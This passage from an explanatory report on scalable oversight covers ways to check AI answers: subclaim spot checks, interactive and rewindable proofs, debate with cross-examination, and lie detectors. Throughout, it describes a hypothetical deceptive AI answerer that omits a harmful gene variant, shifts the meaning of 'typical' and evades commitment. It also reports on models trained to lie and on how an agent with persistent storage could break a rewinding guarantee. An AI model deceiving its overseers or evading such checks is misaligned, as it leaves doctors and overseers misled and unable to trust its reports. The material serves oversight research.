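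The test depends on an extraction step that turns words back into a formula, and this step complicates the results. In four of the five datasets, the level of detail needed varied more between repeated attempts at the same formula than between different formulas. Mayrhuber and colleagues conclude that extraction is the main bottleneck. However, the repeats also included randomness in the explainer, so the experiment does not fully separate its effect from that of extraction. Even so, a run may fail because the extraction step misread a good explanation.

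Some explanations may have passed too easily. An explanation that gives only a formula's terms and their directions does not determine its coefficients, so those that passed at that level probably either described very simple formulas or contained more numbers than the level called for. On a second attempt, the extractor also saw its wrong formula and a diagnosis of how large the error was, which an ordinary reader would not have. Testing 200 random inputs can also miss a disagreement confined to a small region. If the formulas disagree on 1% of possible inputs, the test misses it 13% of the time (0.99<sup>200</sup>).

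The experiment also shows that an explanation can be faithful to a formula that describes the data badly. On one synthetic dataset, the formulas accounted for only 12% to 30% of the variation in the data, but 90% of the runs produced an explanation that passed.

Nobody can compare an oracle's answer with a known formula, but checkers could use the reconstruction idea to compare adjacent levels of detail. One checker would read only the short answer and decide how to treat 100 sample patients, while another would do the same from the page-long answer. If the short answer is "It helps most patients", the first checker would give the drug to all 100. The second would withhold it from the ten or so carriers, showing that the short answer left out the exception for them. This compares decisions instead of wording, although both checkers still have to interpret the text correctly.

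### Whether people notice inconsistencies

At the top of the chain, a person has to notice when two answers conflict. For *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues first watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions. The participants treated inconsistencies in ChatGPT's explanations as a sign that it was unreliable. In a larger experiment, 308 people answered difficult questions with help from a fictional AI system whose responses the researchers had prepared in advance.

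Adding an explanation made people rely more on the system's answer, whether it was right or wrong. When the explanation contained an inconsistency, people relied less on wrong answers than they did with a consistent explanation or none. The inconsistencies arose naturally in the prepared responses, so other flaws in those explanations may have contributed to the effect.

In each conflict, both statements also appeared in the same response, where a reader could see them together. A doctor who reads only the longer answer will not see any conflict between levels and may trust that answer more. Kim and colleagues suggest highlighting inconsistencies for readers and testing any such feature with users before release.

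## Splitting a simplified answer into parts that can be checked

Comparing a short answer with a longer one shows whether the two agree, but not whether they are true. One way to find out is to split the answer into *subclaims*, smaller claims that somebody can check one at a time.

1. Split the answer into subclaims, each specific enough that it could turn out to be false.
2. Check each subclaim against a source, by a calculation, by an experiment, or by asking someone for a judgement.
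3. Check that the subclaims together support the answer.

For the drug, "It helps most patients; test for the variant first" might split like this:

| Subclaim | How to check it |
|---|---|
| 90% of patients lack the variant | Source: a genetic survey |
| The drug helps 80% of those patients | Experiment: test stored blood samples from the earlier trial for the variant |
| It helps no carriers and harms 30% of them | The same experiment |
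| It helps 72% of all patients | Calculation: 0.9 × 0.8 |
| One harm is as bad as five benefits are good | Judgement: ask doctors and patients |
| So it is better to test first | See whether the rows above support this |

The doctor can't do all of this alone, but can share the work among people who each need to understand only one row.

A failed check shows that either the subclaim is false or the checker made a mistake, but it doesn't show whether the answerer believed the subclaim. If every row passes, including the last, the doctor has good reason to follow the advice whatever the answerer believes. This is an advantage over the level check, which can pass when both answers are false because they can still agree.

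### The hypothesis behind the method

The method relies on the hypothesis, known as *factored cognition*, that people can justify a hard answer with steps that a person can follow one at a time, even if nobody could follow all of them. If this is true, the length of the full account matters much less, because no single checker has to read it all.

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano report experiments on *debate*, an oversight method in which two AI systems argue before a weaker judge, who decides which answer is better. People played all the roles, and many of the questions came from physics. In each round the debaters gave subclaims, and the debate continued on one of them until it reached something the judge could decide. Barnes and Christiano had hoped that debate could verify anything supported by a step-by-step argument, even one far too long to read, but the experiments made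 them think this was too optimistic.

One reason is that people and models also know things by generalising from experience. A dermatologist who has seen thousands of similar cases may be right to feel 90% sure that a mole is cancerous. Barnes and Christiano think experts can justifiably be 90% confident much more often than they can write an argument in a reasonable time that a layperson could verify step by step.

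An AI system might similarly have learned from millions of medical records that carriers react badly to the drug, without any reasoning about enzymes. To convince the doctor, it would have to construct an argument, which could be sound without being the reason for its answer. Barnes and Christiano note that even an honest debater may have to argue this way. So a checker who verifies every step learns that the answer is well supported, but may learn little about how the system reached it.

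### How many parts to check

An answer may have thousands of subclaims, so the questioner may only be able to do a *spot check*, which verifies a few chosen at random. If a fraction *f* of the subclaims are false, one random check misses them with probability 1 − *f*, and *m* independent checks all miss with probability (1 − *f*)<sup>*m*</sup>. If 5% are false, 60 checks all miss with probability 0.95<sup>60</sup>, or 4.6%. This probability doesn't depend on the total number of subclaims, so 60 checks work as well for a million as for a thousand.

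This protects the questioner only if a wrong answer must contain many false parts. Call an answer *ε-robust* if it stays the same when somebody changes up to a fraction ε of its parts. If an answerer gives a wrong answer to such a question, more than ε of the parts it presents must be wrong, and *m* random checks all miss with probability at most (1 − ε)<sup>*m*</sup>. The number of checks needed is roughly 3/ε:

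| Robustness, ε | Checks needed to keep the chance of missing every error below 5% |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The answerer must commit to all the parts before it learns which ones the questioner will check. Otherwise it can fix only those parts and leave errors in the rest. The checks also have to be reliable. If a checker recognises a false subclaim only 80% of the time, the chance that 60 checks find no false subclaim rises from 4.6% to 8.6%.

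Whether a spot check is enough depends on what the questioner wants to conclude. Suppose the answerer supports its advice with 1,000 patient records, 720 of which show a benefit. The claim that the treatment helps most patients would be false only if at least 220 of those records were wrong, and 13 random checks would miss that many errors only 4% of the time.

The advice to test for the variant is much more fragile. Among the 100 carriers, the drug harms 30 and helps none. If the answerer falsely reported 26 of those harms as benefits, treating carriers would seem worthwhile, because 26 benefits outweigh the remaining four harms at five points each. Only 2.6% of the records would be false, and 60 random checks would miss all of them about 21% of the time. A checker who sampled only carriers would need ten checks to bring that chance below 5%, but would have to suspect already that the variant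 matters and have an accurate list of carriers.

### Proofs that need only one answerer

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) turns ε-robustness into a formal guarantee. It uses *interactive proofs*, in which a powerful but untrusted *prover* tries to convince a weaker *verifier* that a claim is true. The task is a computation that queries an "oracle", meaning here any black box that answers questions, such as human judgement or a database. One of the paper's examples is a long legal contract written by an AI system. Whether each passage is correct depends on human judgement, but having a person read the whole contract every time would cost too much.

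Their fastest protocol for robust computations works as follows:

1. The prover carries out the whole computation and lists every question to the oracle with its answer. It sends the verifier a short cryptographic fingerprint of the list, which commits it to those entries.
2. The prover gives a cryptographic proof that this list of answers leads to the claimed result. The verifier can check the proof without repeating the computation.
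3. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random. The prover reveals them, and the verifier puts those questions to the oracle directly.

For ε = 5%, the verifier asks 40 questions, even if the full computation involves a million. If more than 5% of the listed answers are wrong, the chance that the verifier misses all of them is at most 1/*e*², or 13.5%. Running the spot check twice would reduce this bound to 1.8%.

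The guarantee doesn't assume that any AI system is truthful. Debate, by comparison, needs two systems of similar ability and an incentive for one of them to tell the truth. Chen and colleagues think these assumptions may be unrealistic. A later section describes a related condition for debates, called ρ-stability.

The amount of work required depends on how strong a guarantee the verifier needs. The protocol above takes only a constant number of rounds, but it is secure only against a prover with realistic computing power, which can't break the cryptography. Chen and colleagues also give a version that is secure against a prover with unlimited computing power. If later questions depend on the answers to earlier ones, that version needs about *d*/ε questions, ignoring smaller factors, where *d* is the number of levels of dependence. Ten levels therefore require roughly ten times as many questions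 as one. The verifier's running time also grows with ε times the length of the full list.

Some condition like robustness is unavoidable. Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no single-prover system of this kind can work for every computation that uses an oracle. If the result depends on every answer being right, the verifier has to check them all. Chen and colleagues found one other exception, for oracles whose answers follow a low-degree polynomial. These oracles have so much structure that the verifier only needs to ask one question at a random point, but human judgement is unlikely to have that structure.

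Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy could make many tasks robust, for example by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. This helps against scattered mistakes, but a dishonest prover can concentrate its false answers on one fact. Suppose a conclusion needs 100 facts to be true. If one person judges each fact, changing one of the 100 answers (1%) overturns the conclusion. If five people judge each fact, changing three of the 500 answers (0.6%) reverses the majority on one fact and overturns the conclusion, which makes it slightly less robust by the ε measure. Chen and colleagues list developing a theory of redundancy as an open problem.

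If the oracle is human judgement, passing the protocol shows only that human judges would have reached the same result by answering every question themselves. A prover that follows the instrumental policy can therefore pass by agreeing with judges who have never heard of the gene variant.

The verifier also needs a description of the computation. The protocols therefore suit tasks that a person knows how to do but doesn't have time to do, such as reviewing every passage of a contract. They don't suit tasks for which the person has no procedure, such as a doctor predicting a new drug's effects. Chen and colleagues do not resolve that case, and they have not yet tested the protocols in experiments.

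### When one wrong part is enough

In many arguments, a single false step can make the conclusion wrong. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is false, checking 60 at random finds it only 6% of the time. A 95% chance of finding it requires checking 950 steps, so sampling saves almost no work.

Chains also put honest answerers at a disadvantage. If a judge is 99% sure of each of 30 necessary steps, and the possible errors are independent, the judge can be only 74% sure of the whole chain (0.99<sup>30</sup>). Barnes and Christiano found a similar problem in their physics debates, where two honest arguments each reached around 30 steps before half of the argument was written out. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident at the end of a branch to favour the honest side, and Barnes and Christiano thought this was probably too much to ask.

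They concluded that people can trust an argument when it is small enough to search for flaws, or robust enough that only many flaws would make it wrong. They also believe many important decisions have no supporting argument of either kind. A dishonest debater can make this problem worse by splitting an argument so that nobody can find the false step, as a later section explains.

### What splitting catches and what it misses

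Splitting works well when each part makes a prediction that a test could refute. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, split up explanations of game-playing programs. They trained three programs to play Crafter, a game about gathering resources and surviving. One program sought diamonds, one hoarded items and one avoided attacking monsters. A language model then explained the programs' decisions in plain English.

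The FAX method splits a draft explanation into claims and tests the doubtful ones by running the program again in an altered situation. For example, a draft might claim that the program made a stone pickaxe to get iron. FAX can remove the iron and rerun the program. If the program still makes the pickaxe, the claim has failed, and FAX deletes or rewrites it. If the tests can't settle a claim, FAX leaves it out or words it as uncertain.

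A language model derived five predictions from each explanation about how the program would act in new situations, and the researchers scored the explanation by running the program to see which predictions were right. Across 41 scenarios, explanations from FAX averaged 0.46, compared with 0.20 for the best rival method, 0.17 for FAX without its testing step, and 0.18 when the model reflected on its draft without any tests. Explanations from a language model on its own scored 0.99 for fluency but 0.14 for faithfulness, so a reader could not have recognised the bad ones by their style.

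A score of 0.46 still means that more than half of the predictions failed. It also isn't the share of true statements, because each explanation produces its own predictions and a simple explanation may produce easy ones. "Faithful" here means agreeing with how the program behaves, which is the common meaning in explainability research. The large improvement was possible because the researchers could rerun the program at will, whereas a doctor can't test how a patient would have fared without the gene variant.

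Splitting an answer into parts can completely miss an error in how the parts fit together. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, built a test from true statements arranged to mislead. In their illustration, Mike is violent, and Amy leaves him and later goes out with John. A retelling that puts the outing first suggests that it caused the violence, even though every event described really happened.

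The researchers started with 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. GPT-4o-mini split each summary into events, and a program shuffled them by a chosen amount. The model then turned the shuffled events into a smooth story in which each event followed the last. People who reviewed 200 of these stories judged that the events were intact in at least 98% and the meaning had changed in at least 96%.

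Zheng and colleagues then used automatic checkers to compare both kinds of summary with the original text. The scores below measure how often a checker rates an accurate summary above a misleading one, and a score of 50 is equivalent to guessing. All three checkers used GPT-4o-mini.

| Method | Average score | Score with the least shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| Check each fact separately | 50.45 | 49.65 |
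| Read the whole text at once | 64.23 | 58.57 |
| Check each fact and the order of events | 65.25 | 57.87 |

Checking the facts separately was no better than guessing, although the same model did noticeably better when it read the whole text. Adding a check on the order of events recovered most of the accuracy lost by splitting the text. But this beat reading the whole text by only one point on average, and it did slightly worse on the subtlest stories. Newer models would probably score higher with all three methods, but no model can detect a change in the order of events by checking each fact separately.

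The misleading stories falsely imply that one event came before another. A splitter could catch this by also listing the order of events as subclaims. However, 20 events form 190 pairs, and causes, comparisons and exceptions would add more relations to check. Somebody has to decide which ones to check, and a splitter that knows less than the answerer may not choose the ones that matter.

Barnes and Christiano ran into the same problem in their debates. A dishonest debater could make claims that were all correct but had a misleading implication. The rules forced the honest debater to choose one claim to dispute, and none of them was false. Barnes and Christiano fixed this by adding a question to every round, which asked which answer was better given the questions and answers so far. The honest debater could then choose that question and explain why the true claims did not support the conclusion.

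A misleading argument about the drug might combine two true subclaims, "72% of patients benefit" and "3% come to harm", with the conclusion "so treat everyone". A doctor who answers the extra question from these two facts alone will probably agree, because they give no reason to think another option is better. In a debate, the opponent can add that all the harm falls on carriers of a gene variant and argue that it is better to test patients first.

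So the extra question helps most when someone involved knows what is missing and has a reason to mention it. A doctor with only one AI to ask could have a fresh copy of it make the best case against the advice. This would reveal the omission if the copy mentioned the variant, but the doctor would learn little if it didn't, since copies can leave out the same thing.

### Formal proofs and their plain-language accounts

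Splitting works best in mathematics, because a computer can check every step. Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a programming language in which each step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. A small program called the kernel checks all the steps, so spot checks are unnecessary and a long proof is as certain as a short one.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem about prime numbers. He made it with the company's AI model Claude, and it consists of 17 million lines of Lean. If one line were false, 60 random checks would have about one chance in 283,000 of finding it. The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof on four grounds:

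1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is correct. It was already part of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, and experts had vetted it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people had compiled it, with identical results.
3. The code proves that exact statement. Two independent tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's version.
4. The proof is valid. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did several independent checkers written in different programming languages.

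Only the first of these depends on human judgement about mathematics, and experts can make that judgement by reading a short statement rather than the 17 million lines. The certificate establishes that the theorem is true, regardless of what Claude believes. Someone who asks a yes-or-no question like this one can be sure of the answer even if they can't follow the full account.

But nobody yet has a short explanation of why the hypothesis is true. Alpöge has not published a written version of the proof, and *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) puts its length at about 60,000 pages. If someone asks Claude to summarise the main idea in a page, the Lean certificate will not verify that summary.

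OpenAI released a written proof and a Lean proof of its result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which govern the flow of fluids. In October 2026, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed that the two proofs do not correspond (described in Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). The successful Lean check therefore does not show whether the written argument is right, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" beside the written proof could easily have assumed that the check applied to it.

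Even the description of a theorem can be broader than the certificate. Torres reports that Alpöge released a proof of the *generalised* Riemann hypothesis, which covers a larger family of functions, but the communities' certificate is for Mathlib's statement of the ordinary hypothesis. A news story that called the generalised version certified would overstate the certificate.

### An AI discovery that people simplified

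3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list of *n* add to zero. The textbook method takes about *n*² steps, and for decades many computer scientists assumed no method could do substantially better. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, refuted this assumption with a method that takes about *n*<sup>1.9992</sup> steps. They also lowered the exponent from 3 to 2.9995 for finding the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network.

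Claude discovered the central algorithm. An Anthropic employee had asked an internal model to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions, and it developed the algorithm instead, in one session with no further human input. Its output ran to 16 million tokens, or small pieces of text. Anthropic gave the algorithm to Alman and Vassilevska Williams, who simplified, strengthened and extended it. They left out one of the model's steps and used results that specialists already knew. These changes made the argument easier to check, but they also mean the paper doesn't show how the model reached its answer.

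After the paper was written, Anthropic used an internal model to check the main results in Lean, and the paper lists which ones. Its introduction summarises eight running times, four for whole numbers and four for real numbers. The Lean check covers the four for whole numbers, every lemma and earlier result they depend on, and one further result about networks. Someone who read only "main results" in the abstract might assume that the check covered all eight.

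The introduction also simplifies one of the certified results harmlessly. The Lean version proves an exponent of 2.99942 for shortest paths, while the introduction gives 2.9995, a slightly weaker claim that follows from the proven one.

Later that month, Karingula and Lovett (2026), in *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP*, made the argument simpler still, again with help from AI systems. At its centre is an identity that anyone who knows school algebra can check. Take any numbers *x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub>, *y*<sub>1</sub>, *y*<sub>2</sub>, *y*<sub>3</sub>, *p*<sub>1</sub>, *p*<sub>2</sub>, *q*<sub>1</sub> and *q*<sub>2</sub>, and set *p*<sub>3</sub> = 0 and *q*<sub>3</sub> = −*q*<sub>1</sub> − *q*<sub>2</sub>. Then

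Σ<sub>*j*=1,2,3</sub> [(*x*<sub>1</sub> + *p*<sub>*j*</sub>)(*y*<sub>*j*</sub> + *q*<sub>*j*</sub>) + (*x*<sub>2</sub> − *p*<sub>*j*</sub>)*y*<sub>*j*</sub>] − (*x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub>)(*y*<sub>1</sub> + *y*<sub>2</sub> + *y*<sub>3</sub>) = *p*<sub>1</sub>*q*<sub>1</sub> + *p*<sub>2</sub>*q*<sub>2</sub>.

Multiplying out each bracket gives (*x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub>)*y*<sub>*j*</sub> + *x*<sub>1</sub>*q*<sub>*j*</sub> + *p*<sub>*j*</sub>*q*<sub>*j*</sub>. When the three brackets are added, the first terms cancel the subtracted product, the second terms add up to zero because the three *q*'s do, and only the right-hand side remains.

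Although the identity uses seven multiplications to do the work of two, it saves time because many calculations can share the six products inside the sum. Karingula and Lovett arrange them so that each shared product serves *k* different outputs, which leaves only 6/*k* shared products per output. The rest of the proof applies this rule repeatedly, counts the products needed, and cites known results to connect the count with 3SUM and shortest paths. A reader can therefore check the parts by algebra, by counting and by looking up sources.

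The simpler proof gives weaker exponents, as Karingula and Lovett state in the first sentence of their abstract. They prove only that some improvement on 2 and 3 exists, without trying to make it large. Their proof is enough for a reader who asks whether the old assumption about 3SUM was false, but a reader who wants the fastest known method needs the longer paper.

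## Drilling down with follow-up questions

A doctor who can't get every subclaim checked can follow one line of support instead. The doctor picks one point in the answer and asks what supports it, then picks one of the supporting claims and asks again, until a reply contains something a person can check.

Drilling down can save a lot of work. Suppose each claim rests on three others and the support goes six levels deep. The bottom level then contains 3<sup>6</sup> = 729 claims, but drilling down takes only six questions and one check. But somebody has to choose the right branch at each level. If one of the 729 claims is false and the doctor chooses at random, the chance of finding it is 1 in 729. Someone who picks the right branch 80% of the time at each level has a 26% chance (0.8<sup>6</sup>). A later section describes arguments in which nobody can tell which branch to follow.

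### A conversation about the drug

The table shows how four questions might go with an honest reporter and with an answerer that is hiding the gene variant.

| The doctor's question | Honest reporter | Answerer hiding the variant |
|---|---|---|
| Does the drug work? | "It helps most patients." | "It helps most patients." |
| What are the grounds for that? | "In a trial, 72% of patients benefited and 3% came to harm." | "In a trial, 72% of patients benefited and 3% came to harm." |
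| What did the harmed patients have in common? | "They all carried one gene variant." | "Nothing. The harm was random." |
| How could I check? | "Test the trial's stored blood samples for the variant." | "Look through their medical records." |

The first two replies are identical and true. The third question forces the dishonest answerer to either reveal the variant or say something false. Until then, the answerer had misled the doctor only by omission.

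The false reply is also easier to refute than the omission was. If a laboratory compares the genes of all 1,000 trial patients, it will find a variant that all 30 harmed patients carry but only 10% of patients overall have. A check of the medical records would show nothing unusual, so the doctor should not let the answerer choose the final check.

The doctor only had to ask about the 3%, without already knowing about the variant. A doctor who instead asked how the drug works might have learned a lot about enzymes and still prescribed the drug to everyone. The answerer could also have falsely claimed not to know what the harmed patients had in common, and a blood test can't expose a lie about what the answerer knows.

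### Why memory matters

In an ordinary conversation, a language model can read everything said so far when it writes each reply. A model that is hiding something can therefore adjust its story to suit the latest question.

Suppose the answerer argues that the drug is safe for typical patients, and that the doctor's patients are typical, so all of them should take it. If the doctor doubts that the drug is safe, the answerer can say that "typical" means people without unusual gene variants. If the doctor doubts that the patients are typical, it can say that the word means ordinary adults. Each defence works on its own, and the doctor will probably hear only one of them.

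A fresh copy of the answerer can't settle this, because it has no record of the argument or of what "typical" meant there. The doctor needs a copy that has a record of the argument but not of the challenge that followed.

### Questioning a saved copy

Barnes and Christiano's team ran into the same problem when people debated physics questions. *Writeup*, the project's first progress report, describes a debate about an iceberg with air trapped inside. One debater used "the iceberg" to mean sometimes just the ice and sometimes the ice and the air, depending on which helped answer the current objection. The opponent could ask for clarification or explain the trick to the judge, but neither worked reliably in the little space available.

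The team's solution was *cross-examination*, which Barnes and Christiano describe as follows:

1. Whenever a debater makes a statement, save a copy of that debater.
2. Let the debate continue into one branch of the argument.
3. Let the opponent put questions to the saved copy, which doesn't know which branch the debate pursued.
4. Let the opponent quote the replies to the judge.

*Writeup* gives a small example about prime numbers. There are four primes up to 10, but a dishonest debater claims there are five, with three between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. Both parts are true if "between" includes 5, but then the debater has counted 5 twice. The opponent asks a saved copy whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5. If it doesn't, the claim of two primes is false. If it does, the two parts overlap and can't be added to get the total.

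The doctor can use the same method by asking a saved copy, "Which patients are not typical?" If the copy mentions carriers of the variant, the doctor knows that the argument doesn't cover them. If it replies that every adult is typical, the claim that the drug is safe for typical patients is false, because the drug harms 30% of carriers. The doctor still has to discover this harm by other means, but the answerer can no longer defend the claim by redefining "typical."

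A dishonest debater may try to avoid committing to an answer by giving different answers at random. Asking several copies of the debater the same question exposes this. If each copy says "yes" with probability 60% and "no" with probability 40%, ten copies will give at least one of each 99.4% of the time. Refusing to answer also hurts the debater, because the opponent can show the refusal to the judge if the debater later relies on the same claim. *Writeup* leaves open whether some mixture of evasion and inconsistency would defeat the method.

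In theory, cross-examination lets an honest debater settle questions whose full solution is exponentially long (a class of problems called NEXP), while ordinary debate reaches only problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory (PSPACE). For example, one step of an argument might involve a list too long for the judge to read. A short description would fit many different lists, but the opponent can pin down any entry by questioning saved copies of the debater. These results assume that both debaters have unlimited computing power, which no real system has.

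The opponent in a debate also has an advantage over the doctor, who without such help has to guess which question will cause trouble. The opponent is a copy of the same system as the other side, so it should have the same knowledge and be able to identify that question.

### Substitutes for saved copies in human debates

In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Beth Barnes said that saved copies of a debater had made debate seem much more promising to her, because they force the debater to stay consistent. But the experiments used human debaters, who can't be copied, so the team devised two substitutes.

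In the first, called backtracking, a debater who receives an unexpected answer can return the debate to the statement in question. The other debater confirms what it meant, and they replay the debate from there. This requires good faith, because a losing debater could keep backtracking forever.

The second uses teams of two. When a debater faces a question about an earlier statement, a teammate who has seen the debate only up to that statement answers it too. In the version in *Writeup*, the challenger's own teammate then sees both answers and guesses which came from the person who had seen less. A correct guess wins the debate. The researchers had not tested this version, and it has a weakness because a blind guess is right half the time, so a debater who expects to lose may as well challenge. Barnes and Christiano later described a simpler rule in which the teammate's answer replaces the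 debater's. This rewards debaters for leaving clear notes about what they mean.

### Rewinding with a mathematical guarantee

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) turns the idea of a saved copy into a proof system called a *rewindable interactive proof*. Like the interactive proofs in the previous section, it has an untrusted prover, a weaker verifier and an oracle such as human judgement, but here the verifier can also rewind the prover to any earlier state and continue from there.

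For a long computation that consults the oracle many times, it works roughly like this:

1. The prover carries out the computation and records every answer from the oracle and the result of every step. It keeps this record in an error-correcting code, which spreads each entry over many positions, so that changing one entry changes many of them.
2. The verifier saves the prover's state.
3. To read one position in the record, the verifier asks for it and then restores the saved state before asking for another.
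4. The verifier reads enough positions to check that the recorded answers lead to the claimed result. It also picks some of the recorded answers at random and puts the same questions to the oracle.

Each reply depends only on the saved state and the current question. The prover might still lie, but its reply to every possible question is already fixed, so it gains nothing over a prover that chose all its replies in advance. For this to work, the saved state has to include the prover's source of randomness. With a language model, the verifier would have to save the random seed as well as the conversation.

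Rewinding serves the same purpose as the cryptographic fingerprint in Chen and colleagues' protocol. Because rewinding needs no cryptography, the guarantee holds even against a prover with unlimited computing power.

The main theorem covers ε-robust computations, whose result stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. An honest prover can always convince the verifier of a correct result, and a dishonest prover can convince it of a wrong one with probability at most 1/3. Ten runs, each starting from the same saved state, reduce that probability to at most 1 in 59,049. The verifier asks the oracle roughly 1.8/ε questions per run, however long the computation is. The advice to test for the gene variant remains correct if up to 2.5% of the 1,000 patient records are false, so one run would check 72 records.

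The verifier also has to read the description of the computation once, but can reuse that work for every later input. After that, its running time depends mainly on ε and on the lengths of the input and output.

### A test on handwritten digits

Guan and colleagues tried the protocol on MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits. Their oracle was a small classifier that predicts the digit from six pixels and is right 59.4% of the time. The computation ran the classifier on many random sets of six pixels from one image and checked whether more than half of its predictions matched a proposed digit.

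They varied the number of guesses from 256 to 2<sup>26</sup> (about 67 million). The verifier consulted the classifier a median of about 76 times, and this number hardly changed with the size of the computation. The chance of accepting a wrong result was below one in a trillion. The verifier needed few consultations because reversing the majority would have required changing about 31% of the guesses, which gave each random check a good chance of finding a false one.

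The savings in the verifier's running time were smaller. The verifier was faster than running the whole computation directly only when there were more than about seven million guesses, and at the largest size it took about an eighth of the time. The prover took about 60 times as long as the direct computation. However, the classifier's answers came from a stored table, which made direct computation unusually fast. If each answer required a person or a large AI model, asking 76 questions instead of millions would matter much more.

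The experiment tests how much work the method takes, and it doesn't show that the method is needed for this task. Guan and colleagues point out that the verifier could have estimated the majority by sampling about as many guesses without a prover. They also chose images for which the computation was robust. The protocol would be more useful when later questions depend on earlier answers, because simple sampling can't reproduce that kind of computation.

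It works only if the computation is robust and the prover has no storage that survives a rewind. An AI agent that can write to a file or message another system could keep a record of earlier questions, which would break the guarantee. A developer would therefore have to restore the agent's whole environment along with the model. The experiment did not count the overhead of saving and restoring, but each restore would take time with a large model.

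### How many questions it takes to expose a contradiction

Most questions to an AI system don't involve a computation with a known structure, so the doctor has to rely on finding contradictions. If each question has a 5% chance of exposing one and the questions are independent, *m* questions expose at least one with probability 1 − 0.95<sup>*m*</sup>:

| Questions | Chance of exposing a contradiction |
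|---|---|
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 50 | 92% |
| 100 | 99% |

Saved copies help make the questions independent because no copy can adjust its reply to what another has said. But the questions also have to differ in substance. Asking fifty rewordings of five basic questions may work little better than asking just those five, which would expose a contradiction only 23% of the time.

Honest answerers also contradict themselves, because they misread questions, make arithmetic mistakes and sometimes hold conflicting beliefs. If an honest answerer has a 1% chance per question of appearing to contradict itself, 50 questions will produce at least one false alarm 39% of the time. A doctor who initially thought an answerer was equally likely to be honest or dishonest should be only 70% confident that it is dishonest after catching it in a contradiction.

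Counting contradictions works better than reacting to the first one. The table uses the same invented rates of 5% and 1%.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Dishonest answerer | Honest answerer |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 contradiction in 50 questions | 92% | 39% |
| At least 2 in 50 | 72% | 9% |
| At least 5 in 200 | 97% | 5% |

The doctor can also ask several more copies the two questions that produced the conflict. A random slip will usually disappear, but a real conflict between two parts of a story will recur. A recurring conflict may still come from confusion rather than dishonesty. Zhang and colleagues' finance test gave the models nothing to hide, but their answers were inconsistent on about a tenth of the questions.

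The 5% figure is the weakest part of this calculation, because the chance that a question exposes a contradiction may be zero. Under the instrumental policy, an answerer might reply to every question like a pharmacologist who has never heard of the gene variant, and a thousand questions might expose no contradiction. Only a check against the outside world, such as the blood samples, would reveal the problem.

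### Detecting lies from the replies to later questions

Writing dozens of good follow-up questions is tedious, but software can help. *Cross-Examiner* (2025) describes a program that takes a model's answer to a multiple-choice question, along with the model's explanation. The program extracts simple facts from the explanation, turns them into yes-or-no questions, and works out which replies would be consistent with the explanation. It then puts the questions to the model and flags any reply that doesn't match.

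For example, an answerer might explain that the drug works by acting on a certain enzyme. The program could ask whether that enzyme is active in every patient. An honest "no" would lead the doctor towards the variant, which disables the enzyme.

Other researchers look for signs of lying in replies that don't contradict anything. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) describes a 2023 method by Pacchiardi and colleagues, who asked a model unrelated yes-or-no questions after a possible lie. A simple classifier then used the probabilities the model gave to "yes" and "no". When the models were lying to achieve a goal, it ranked a randomly chosen lie above a randomly chosen honest answer 76% of the time.

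Cooney and colleagues tested that method and three others. They first told 31 open-weight models to lie about facts the models knew, in some cases instructing them to keep lying if challenged. They also trained 13 models to hide something. One detector simply had another AI model read the subject's written reasoning. The other three used the probabilities of replies or the model's internal activity, and these did much worse on models that had learned to lie in training:

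| | Told to lie | Trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy of the three detectors that do not read the reasoning | 0.81–0.85 | 0.50–0.65 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of a detector's accuracy on lies and its accuracy on honest answers, so a score of 0.50 is no better than guessing. The best of the three was a new method that examines a model's internal activity while the model answers a question about whether it lied.

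The detector that read the models' reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained models, but the comparison favoured it because Cooney and colleagues had chosen models that admitted the truth in their written reasoning. They did this to be sure that the models were lying. Any such test has a similar problem, because researchers can include a lie only if they already have some way to recognise it. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

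One of their trained models suggests a better kind of follow-up question, which is to request an ordinary task that can reveal what the model denies knowing. The researchers had trained this model to believe that the user was female and to deny knowing the user's gender. When the user asked directly, it said it had no information. But when the user asked it to translate a sentence about going to a bakery into French, it used the feminine forms "allée" and "contente".

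A doctor could try something similar by giving a saved copy the genetic records of 100 patients and asking it to choose whom to treat first. If the copy keeps putting the same ten patients last, the doctor can ask what they have in common. A more careful answerer would ignore the variant here too, but it would then have to recommend treatments it predicts will cause harm.

Asking a model directly whether it was honest has given mixed results. *Did you lie?* reports some success with detectors trained on such questions, but *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports that a similar question made little difference overall. The researchers asked the model whether it had responded truthfully, filled in the answer "yes" themselves, and then ran a lie detector on the model's internal activity. This greatly improved detection for Llama models on one dataset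 but had no effect on another, and it made detection slightly or moderately worse for Qwen models.

### Whether judges benefit from questioning one adviser

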